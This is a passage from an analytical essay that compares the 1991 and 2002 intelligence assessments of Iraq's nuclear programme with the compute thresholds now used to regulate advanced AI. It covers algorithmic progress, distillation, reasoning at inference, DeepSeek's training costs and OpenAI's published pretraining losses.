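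Suppliers also added calutron parts to the trigger list, including magnet pole pieces more than 2 metres across. The magnets at Tarmiya were far larger, but Iraq had ordered their iron cores as rough castings, and a foundry that received the same order today might still not recognize its nuclear purpose.

### What the reforms have found

Later discoveries of undeclared enrichment give the reforms a mixed record.

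| Case | Method | How it came to light | What the new safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2002–2003 | Centrifuges, some laser work | An exiled opposition group publicly named the site at Natanz | Swipes found enriched uranium at a workshop where Iran had denied enriching any |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges | British and American intelligence on A. Q. Khan's supply network, and the seizure of a shipment of parts | Inspectors checked Libya's account after it gave up the program |
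| South Korea, 2004 | Lasers | The government declared it | The Additional Protocol, newly in force there, required the declaration |
| Iran, 2009 | Centrifuges | American, British and French intelligence found the plant at Fordow | Inspectors visited after Iran admitted to the site |

The Iranian workshop, Kalaye Electric in Tehran, is the best example of why sampling is useful. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there until August 2003 and renovated the building in the meantime, but the swipes still picked up enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. Much of the highly enriched uranium (HEU) turned out to have arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan. The particles were therefore evidence that Iran had lied about testing, but they also wrongly suggested that it had made HEU.

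South Korea is the only case in the table whose main method was not the centrifuge. In 2000, scientists there used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The government reported the work because a new rule under the Additional Protocol required it to; no export alarm or satellite had revealed it. This was a success for the protocol, but it is little evidence of how the protocol would perform against a government determined to hide something.

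In Iran and Libya, as in Iraq in 1991, intelligence agencies or exiles found the sites, and inspectors then established what had happened there. The reforms have done more to help inspectors investigate known sites than to help anyone find hidden ones. Neither Iran nor Libya built calutrons on an industrial scale, so the new system remains untested against a large program that uses a neglected method.

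Inspectors can also lose access to a program whose sites and enrichment method are already known. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it. After Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities, but at the start of 2026 they had not returned to the bombed sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The agency could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which amounts to more than ten significant quantities.

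### From a surprise to a presumption

American intelligence agencies drew their own lesson from 1991, and it helped lead them into the opposite error in 2002. The WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, said in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

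The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, begins the story with the end of the Gulf War. The agencies then learned that the nuclear program had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". The commission called this a "humbling discovery" and found that it had "a major influence" on assessments for years. The same chapter allows the stages of the reasoning to be dated:

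- 1994: The agencies agree that Iraq is determined to rebuild its program in secret but has not started. They expect it to choose centrifuges.
- October 1997: They estimate that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. They have no firm evidence that it has begun, but six years have passed since the war, and they cannot say whether the clock has started.
- December 2000: UN inspectors have been gone for two years. Iraq still does not appear to have taken major steps.
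- March 2001: Intelligence reports show Iraq trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes.
- October 2002: A National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal kind of joint judgment, concludes that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear program and will probably have a weapon within the decade.

In the opening lines of the estimate's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies said they believed they were "seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was so good at hiding them, and they cited what investigators had learned after the Gulf War as support. In the next sentence they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. The CIA's *Iraq*, a paper on Iraq's expanding weapons programs, also pointed out that Iraq had hidden and lied about its capabilities even before the war.

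The agencies reasoned that Iraq knew how to hide a very large program because it had done so before 1991. A well-hidden program produces little evidence, and they had little evidence, so they concluded that Iraq was probably hiding a program again.

The first two steps were true. The last does not follow, because a country with no program also produces little evidence. The argument gave analysts no way to distinguish a hidden program from no program, yet its conclusion was always that a program existed.

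Silberman told reporters that the agencies had worked from presumptions "based on what they had seen in 1991" (RFE/RL, 2005). His commission thought the original suspicion was reasonable but objected that it had hardened until analysts required evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its program. They had no such source, so in practice they could not have reached that conclusion.

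The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a similar verdict in July 2004. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *System Failure or Sudden Shift?* (2004), the committee blamed weak analysis, poor management and collection, a failure to share information, and "group think".

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on the tubes. They were 81 millimetres across and made of 7075-T6 alloy, and authorities abroad had seized a shipment on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges. The US Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, thought they were more likely meant as bodies for a small artillery rocket, the Nasser 81.

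The commission considered separately whether the tubes would suit a centrifuge and whether they would suit a rocket, two questions the agencies had tended to treat as one.

It was debatable whether the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but badly. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines with the narrow tubes to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country trying to get the bomb had ever run so many. The department also thought the tube walls were too thick. The CIA had a contractor spin a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute, and later tests led only to a dispute over whether the tubes or the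 test equipment had failed.

The CIA's analysts answered the charge of inefficiency by arguing that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best, and that older designs with aluminium rotors were the only centrifuges it had built without extensive foreign help. Analysts should have made almost the same argument about calutrons in the 1980s. The Department of Energy's reply, that Iraq would surely return to the better German design, resembles the reasoning that had led experts to dismiss calutrons. On this point the CIA had learned from 1991, and its argument was a good reason to keep considering the centrifuge explanation.

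The rocket question was much easier, and the agencies that got it wrong had no such excuse. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in the Nasser 81 rocket. The tubes it was now trying to buy had exactly the same dimensions as that rocket's tubes, including wall thickness. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries also made rockets from the alloy.

The CIA had relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. Iraq had probably copied the rocket from the Italian Medusa. When a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, the agency refused in early September 2002, saying it already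 knew the tubes were for centrifuges.

The estimate also treated a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. The CIA thought the tight manufacturing tolerances suggested the tubes were for centrifuges. Energy replied that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges before, and that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often demand more precision than they need.

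Iraq said, correctly, that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA and the Army's analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence of deception.

### The dissents

The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It based this judgment on Iraq's other purchases, such as magnets and balancing machines, and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The commission thought this position made little sense. An Energy analyst admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding.

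The State Department's intelligence bureau was more consistent. In a dissent printed with the *Key Judgments*, it accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but found the evidence of a comprehensive program inadequate. It noted that Iraq was ordering very large quantities of tubes and taking unusually little care to hide the purchases. It refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb because it saw no program on which to base a prediction.

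The bureau had no secret information that the other agencies lacked, but it declined to fill gaps in the evidence by assuming that Iraq was still doing what it had done before 1991.

The public saw little of this disagreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq*, the unclassified version released before the war mentioned only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes. The fuller excerpts published in July 2003 showed that entire agencies had dissented. The public version, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, described the tubes as part of Iraq's "aggressive attempts" to obtain prohibited material.

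### What investigators found after the invasion

The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons after the invasion of March 2003. Its first leader was David Kay, who had led the inspectors to the nuclear documents in 1991. The group found no hidden program. According to *Case Study*, it concluded that Iraq's enrichment work, including centrifuges and calutrons, had essentially ended in 1991 and that its ability to restart that work had decayed since.

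The group judged that Iraq's rocket program best explained the tubes, and found no sign of a design for an 81-millimetre centrifuge. Jafar, the physicist who had run the calutron program, told interrogators that making rotors from such tubes was possible but impractical. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better. It was using them in its rocket work.

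Some details fitted the rocket explanation poorly. Before the war Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes made at home while still trying to buy more precise ones abroad. The group attributed this to pressure on frightened engineers. Rockets were landing too far apart, the head of military industry wanted quick results, and the engineers tightened the specifications instead of finding the cause. An analyst in Washington could hardly have known this, but could have allowed for such reasons.

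The estimate also mistook former calutron engineers for centrifuge specialists. It cited the staff of a planned magnet factory as evidence of renewed enrichment because many of them had supposedly worked on centrifuges before the Gulf War. They had in fact come from the old electromagnetic program, which the agency behind the claim had failed to detect in 1990.

The inspectors assessed the evidence better than the intelligence agencies did. IAEA staff returned to Iraq in November 2002, examined the rocket program and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. Soon after receiving copies of the documents behind the reported uranium deal with Niger, they also showed that the documents were forged. One described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The CIA had had access to the same documents since October 2002 but had not examined them critically.

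Ellen Laipson, a former vice chair of the council that produces national intelligence estimates, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation* that by the mid-1990s UNSCOM knew more about Iraq than any government did. American intelligence analysts still tended to assume that a UN body could not be as tough-minded as they were. That assumption would have had some basis in 1991, since IAEA inspectors had spent a decade at Tuwaitha without noticing the calutrons, but it was out of date by 2002.

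### How much of the error came from 1991

The surprise of 1991 cannot fully explain the error of 2002. The memory of it was freshest in the early 1990s, yet American assessments stayed fairly cautious for a decade, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that they were reasonable until 2002.

Carnegie's researchers put more weight on the approach of war. They noted that official statements became much more alarming from mid-2002 with no public sign of new evidence to match, and that the agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks. Silberman and Robb found no analyst who had changed a judgment under political pressure. Laipson thought their question was too narrow. Analysts were working for confident officials who openly disdained contrary views, and she doubted that anyone needed to ask for a change of wording.

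The tubes also help explain the timing, because they were the first physical object the agencies had to argue about. Most plausibly, the experience of 1991 led analysts to expect a hidden program, the tubes seemed to confirm it, and the coming war made it risky to wait. According to the commission, the council that produces the estimates later observed that analysts in 2002 had feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

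Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general whose critique the Carnegie Endowment describes, thought that Israeli intelligence had also exaggerated Iraq's arsenal. He traced the habit to the punishment of those who had failed to foresee the Yom Kippur War of 1973. He argued that analysts who give bleak warnings are treated as heroes if they are right and escape criticism if they are wrong, because everyone is relieved.

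But an intelligence failure does not have to distort later judgments this badly. Britain had missed the calutrons too, yet a 2004 review led by Lord Butler, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, praised the British nuclear assessments of the late 1990s. Their writers had considered alternative explanations and openly explained where and why earlier assessments had gone wrong. Butler found the chemical and biological weapons assessments less sound because their writers had applied a different "burden of proof" to Iraq's statements. Past mistakes influenced British judgment in both fields, but they distorted the chemical and biological assessments much more than the nuclear ones.

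The National Security Archive (2012) obtained a 2006 CIA study of the agency's own conduct and reports that it faulted analysts for failing to see events "through an Iraqi prism", as a paranoid dictatorship would. In Time's summary of the agency's explanation, analysts believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

### Considering more routes without lowering the standard of proof

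The discovery of the calutrons gave analysts good reason to consider more ways a state might get the bomb. In 2002 they instead accepted weaker evidence for the centrifuge, the route they already expected, and gave too little thought to the possibility that the tubes had nothing to do with uranium.

Considering more routes and lowering the standard of proof affect different parts of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds of a hypothesis by the strength of a new clue. Considering more routes changes the old odds but not the strength of each clue. An analyst who had given calutrons no chance now gives them a few percent and checks for large substations. Lowering the standard of proof exaggerates the strength of each clue, so the analyst treats a tube that could fit a centrifuge almost as if it had no other use.

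Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1, that the tubes are for centrifuges, then learns that they match Iraq's declared rocket in alloy, diameter and wall thickness. Such a close match is nearly certain if the tubes are for rockets, but has perhaps a 5 percent chance of occurring by coincidence if they are for centrifuges. The odds therefore fall by a factor of about 20, to 0.2, and the probability that the tubes are for centrifuges falls to 17 percent. These figures are illustrative, but even an analyst who was very suspicious of Iraq should have concluded from the match that the tubes were probably for rockets.

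Iraq's own explanation should have counted for almost nothing either way. An honest government would have said the tubes were for rockets, and a lying one would have said the same. Analysts who took the statement as a sign of guilt made an error that can be proved from the arithmetic of probability:

P(program) = P(program | denial) × P(denial) + P(program | no denial) × P(no denial)

The probability that Iraq has a program, as judged before Iraq speaks, must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible response, weighted by how likely each response is. So if a denial makes a program more likely, the absence of a denial must make it less likely. Analysts who treated a denial as evidence of a program, and would also have treated an admission as proof of one, broke this rule. The commission made the same point when it called the centrifuge theory one that "literally could not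 be disproved".

A search that finds nothing should also lower the estimated probability that a program exists, and a more thorough search should lower it further. If inspectors would detect a working centrifuge program 60 percent of the time, a clean report lowers a 50 percent probability to 29 percent. Clean reports from before 1991 deserved little weight because inspectors had seen only a small part of one site. By the winter of 2002 inspectors had wider access and better tools, so their reports deserved more weight.

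Searching harder can also mislead analysts, because it turns up more ambiguous material. Satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. Chemical weapons analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown, and they mistook the additional activity in the images for an increase in activity at the sites.

The commission wanted analysts to test alternative explanations against each new piece of evidence, and agencies to set up groups with a licence to be "troublesome". It added that such groups must sometimes argue that a threat is smaller than everyone believes. Here it was criticising the Team B exercise of the 1970s, in which outside experts challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union, for only ever taking the harder line.

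## Training compute as the watched route in AI, and gains that come by others

Governments that regulate advanced AI also depend on an indicator, training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In late 2026, developers in the European Union face extra duties if a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and developers in California face them above 10²⁶.

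Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximation for its cost:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the European threshold.

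### Why governments watch compute

Training data, algorithms and finished models are all easy to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three ways in which compute is different. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a physical site and a lot of power. Governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from some buyers. Operations can also be counted, so lawmakers can write a specific number into a law.

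Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and that these factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and lithography machines. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. If each chip draws a little over a kilowatt, including cooling, 100,000 chips need more than 100 megawatts, about as much as Iraq supplied to the main hall at Tarmiya.

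Compute also tracked capability well for years. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give a common form of the curve:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from experiments. Before building a larger model, a developer could use this curve to forecast how well it would predict text. Better prediction usually brought better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The training compute of leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year.

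Regulators are less able to check compute than this suggests. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have shown this only in data centres whose operators cooperate. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect unreported training runs.

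### The thresholds in late 2026

| Rule | Compute threshold | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Report training runs to the federal government |

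A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. California adds heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. METR's *Notes*, from an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also list New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among state measures on advanced AI developers.

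California's total includes compute for later training of the same model, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither it nor the European threshold includes inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion to the hardware paper, reports that none of the thresholds it examined mentioned inference. Some duties, such as reporting incidents, apply to models in use, but only after a model has qualified by its training compute or by special designation.

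A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two opposite ways, and adjusting it to fix one problem makes the other worse. As training runs grow, more ordinary models cross it, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European figure to 10²⁶ for that reason. Better methods also let developers match earlier leading capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.

### Algorithmic progress

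Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given AI capability. Researchers express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is r and a capability needs C₀ operations today, then after t years it needs

C = C₀ / rᵗ

Published estimates of r run from 3 to 60, according to Barnett. The gap is so wide partly because researchers are measuring different things.

The estimate of 3 comes from a study of pretraining. Researchers collected results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation relating loss to model size, amount of data and year of publication. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This method leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, which has since become a large source of gains.

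Other researchers start from test scores. The difficulty is that tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their equation is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is here the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps scores between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent. The equation can link a 2020 model to a 2025 model through the models and tests between them, even if the two never took the same test. Researchers can then ask how much compute successive models needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues obtained estimates of algorithmic progress that were higher than earlier ones but broadly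 consistent with them.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 each year. Unlike the first developer, followers know that the goal is reachable, can read about methods that worked, and may be able to train on the earlier model's output. Such an estimate also includes improvements in data and in later stages of training.

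The estimate is fragile. A commenter on the post pointed out that its detailed results ranged from about 1.15 to more than 19,000, and into the billions if xAI's Grok 4 was included. The commenter wanted one figure for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini, probably because a follower can easily use less compute than a model that used a lot for its level of ability. An average over such different cases may not describe any of them well.

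For a compute threshold, however, catching up is the relevant quantity. A regulator needs to know how long it will take before developers can reach a capability below the threshold that once required a run above it. For a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, the time until it needs only 10²⁴ is

t = ln 10 / ln r

At a rate of 3 this gives 2.1 years, and at 60 about 7 months. The table adds the time until one home graphics card could do the training in a year, assuming the card performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. It also includes a rate of 6, the upper end of the range Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report.

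| Yearly factor | 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP to one home graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 7.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.0 years |

The last column extrapolates each rate far beyond the evidence, since nobody knows whether a small computer could ever train a model with the abilities of a current one. Barnett uses the same limiting case to mark when control through compute would probably become infeasible. The middle column is less speculative. Even at the lowest rate, lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten about every two years to keep covering the same capability.

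### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026) separated the two by experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text and compared them on ten fairly easy tests.

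Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have either without the other. Multiplied together, they give a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year, which is below the lowest of Barnett's estimates.

That figure is probably low because the experiment was small. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. Patel and Han explain that much research on model design made very large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips. Small runs cannot show such gains. But they may overstate the gains from careful selection of text, because large models have more room to learn from text of mixed quality.

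The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had recommended. By 2025, researchers were using copies of the whole public web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model. This filtering takes far less compute than a large training run.

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that a model generates. Patel and Han did not test it, but they think a crucial question is whether it can extend the supply of text without making models worse, because people are not writing another internet's worth of text and developers can filter the existing text only so far.

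### Reinforcement learning and distillation

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at particular kinds of work. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem with a known answer, many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. This stage used to take much less compute than pretraining, but its share has been growing.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The compute thresholds count the operations used for this training, but not how much capability each operation adds. If a small amount of reinforcement learning improves a model a great deal, its compute total hardly changes.

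Distillation transfers ability from a stronger model to a weaker one. Developers collect the stronger model's answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and train the weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can then reach a level that would have taken far more compute to reach independently. Someone must still train the stronger model first, usually in a large run. Regulators who watch compute therefore have a good chance of seeing a new capability when it first appears, but a poorer chance of following its spread.

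### Longer reasoning at inference

A finished model can also do better if it spends more computation on each question. It can write out a longer chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many answers and choose the most common one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern, found in several experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points until the model reaches the limit of what it can do.

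A model performs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, so the model with 100 billion parameters described earlier needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens instead, it needs about 10¹⁶. That is 50 times as much computation and may produce a much better answer, but it is a billionth of the computation used in the training run.

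Across millions of users, inference adds up to a very large amount of computation. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference, before reasoning models existed. But a threshold for training compute is the same whether a model answers at once or thinks for an hour. Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately takes only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. He offers no measured case of a reduction this large, so the example shows how longer reasoning can replace training compute, but not how much it usually replaces.

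Capability measurements suggest that the trade matters in practice. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index based on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. The group's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more inference compute and heavier reinforcement learning, so the timing cannot show which contributed most. A fourth measure in that analysis showed no acceleration, but it allowed models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, which may have left them little chance to use their new skills.

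Barnett points out that this route is limited if dangerous performance needs a great deal of inference compute, because only the operators of large data centres can supply that much, and governments may already be watching those centres. The argument does not apply to a model that is dangerous at ordinary levels of use, because a few chips can run a model that took 100,000 chips to train.

Governments could monitor inference directly, but this would be harder than monitoring training because they would have to deal with a vast number of small requests instead of a few long runs, and with the privacy of the people making those requests. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. He judged none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to evade control.

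### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had said that V3's training run cost $5.6 million. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether leading AI still needed so many chips.

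DeepSeek's technical report makes it possible to estimate the training compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V3's training compute was about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 12 times as much. V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. Llama used a lot of compute for its ability, so the comparison overstates V3's efficiency. Even so, DeepSeek had come close to the leading models of the day with a training run that would have fallen below both thresholds.

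The reported chip time is consistent with this estimate. DeepSeek said that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which were made to comply with American export rules. If the estimate is right, each chip performed about 330 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. That efficiency is ordinary for a large run.

The later reassessment concerned what the $5.6 million covered. DeepSeek had multiplied chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many commentators nevertheless compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. At the end of January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Dario Amodei, head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, argued that V3 was about as cheap as one should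 expect from the normal yearly fall in costs. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that the training that turned V3 into R1 had cost $294,000, again excluding the research behind it.

DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, but only after building an expensive research organisation with a large stock of chips. Its chip count would have been a better guide to what it could do than the number of operations in the final training run, which would have led an observer to underestimate the company.

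DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 also gives some of the clearest public figures for the other routes. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from the pretrained V3 using reinforcement learning alone. This raised its score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent with no further training. If the $294,000 is right, the whole step from V3 to R1 cost about a twentieth as much as V3's training run.

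The paper also compares distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0 percent on the same contest. A second copy, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6 percent. OpenAI said at the time that it had seen signs of DeepSeek using the output of OpenAI's models in a similar way. If that is true, part of DeepSeek's saving came from compute that an American company had already paid for.

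### The pretraining losses OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to compare models and inform common safety standards. The measure, called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values are better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

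The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the models' log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the three years before the break.

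The usual equation for loss implies the opposite. Suppose each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The first increase would lower it from 0.4 to 0.2, the second to 0.1, and the third to 0.05. If compute grows at a steady rate, the curve should flatten. A steeper curve means that OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, its methods or data improved much faster, or something was wrong with the measurement.

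METR has not settled on a cause for the acceleration. Cotra and colleagues discuss how to interpret it and what further data would help, but their chart plots loss against release date rather than compute, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus and who wrote that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If that is right, a regulator who watched only the amount of compute would miss much of the change.

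LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years while its research continued and its supply of chips grew. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, it applied two years of accumulated improvements at once and then trained several larger models in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had publicly described a model from that time as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the sharp break is partly an accident of timing, and part of the gain came from more compute. The explanation fits the flat years before the break well. gw does not claim certainty, only that other explanations have to do better.

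Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the data, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and a chart that doesn't correct for this would understate the early progress and exaggerate the later break. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve.

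Capability did not track loss. By Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while Epoch AI's index was rising unusually fast. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. After February 2026, loss fell steeply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor a second index, MCI, showed a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so it would not capture that skill. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports.

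Before 22 November, people outside OpenAI could not draw the curve from public figures. Pachocki called the measurements internal and wrote that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's curve, and Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers rarely share such data. Outsiders could not easily measure the loss themselves, because OpenAI does not release its leading models as they are immediately after pretraining. No compute threshold depends on loss, so regulators did not need the figures to apply one.

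Some outsiders could have suspected a change earlier, because they could test the models OpenAI released and read the kinds of public remarks and trade reporting that gw's explanation relies on exclusively. An evaluator with confidential access to a developer could have learned more. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, a commentator who says he has no private information but strongly suspects that METR saw equivalent figures for Anthropic's models while preparing a report on that company. If so, METR may have had relevant evidence about one developer under terms that kept it from the public.

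### The compute that research needs

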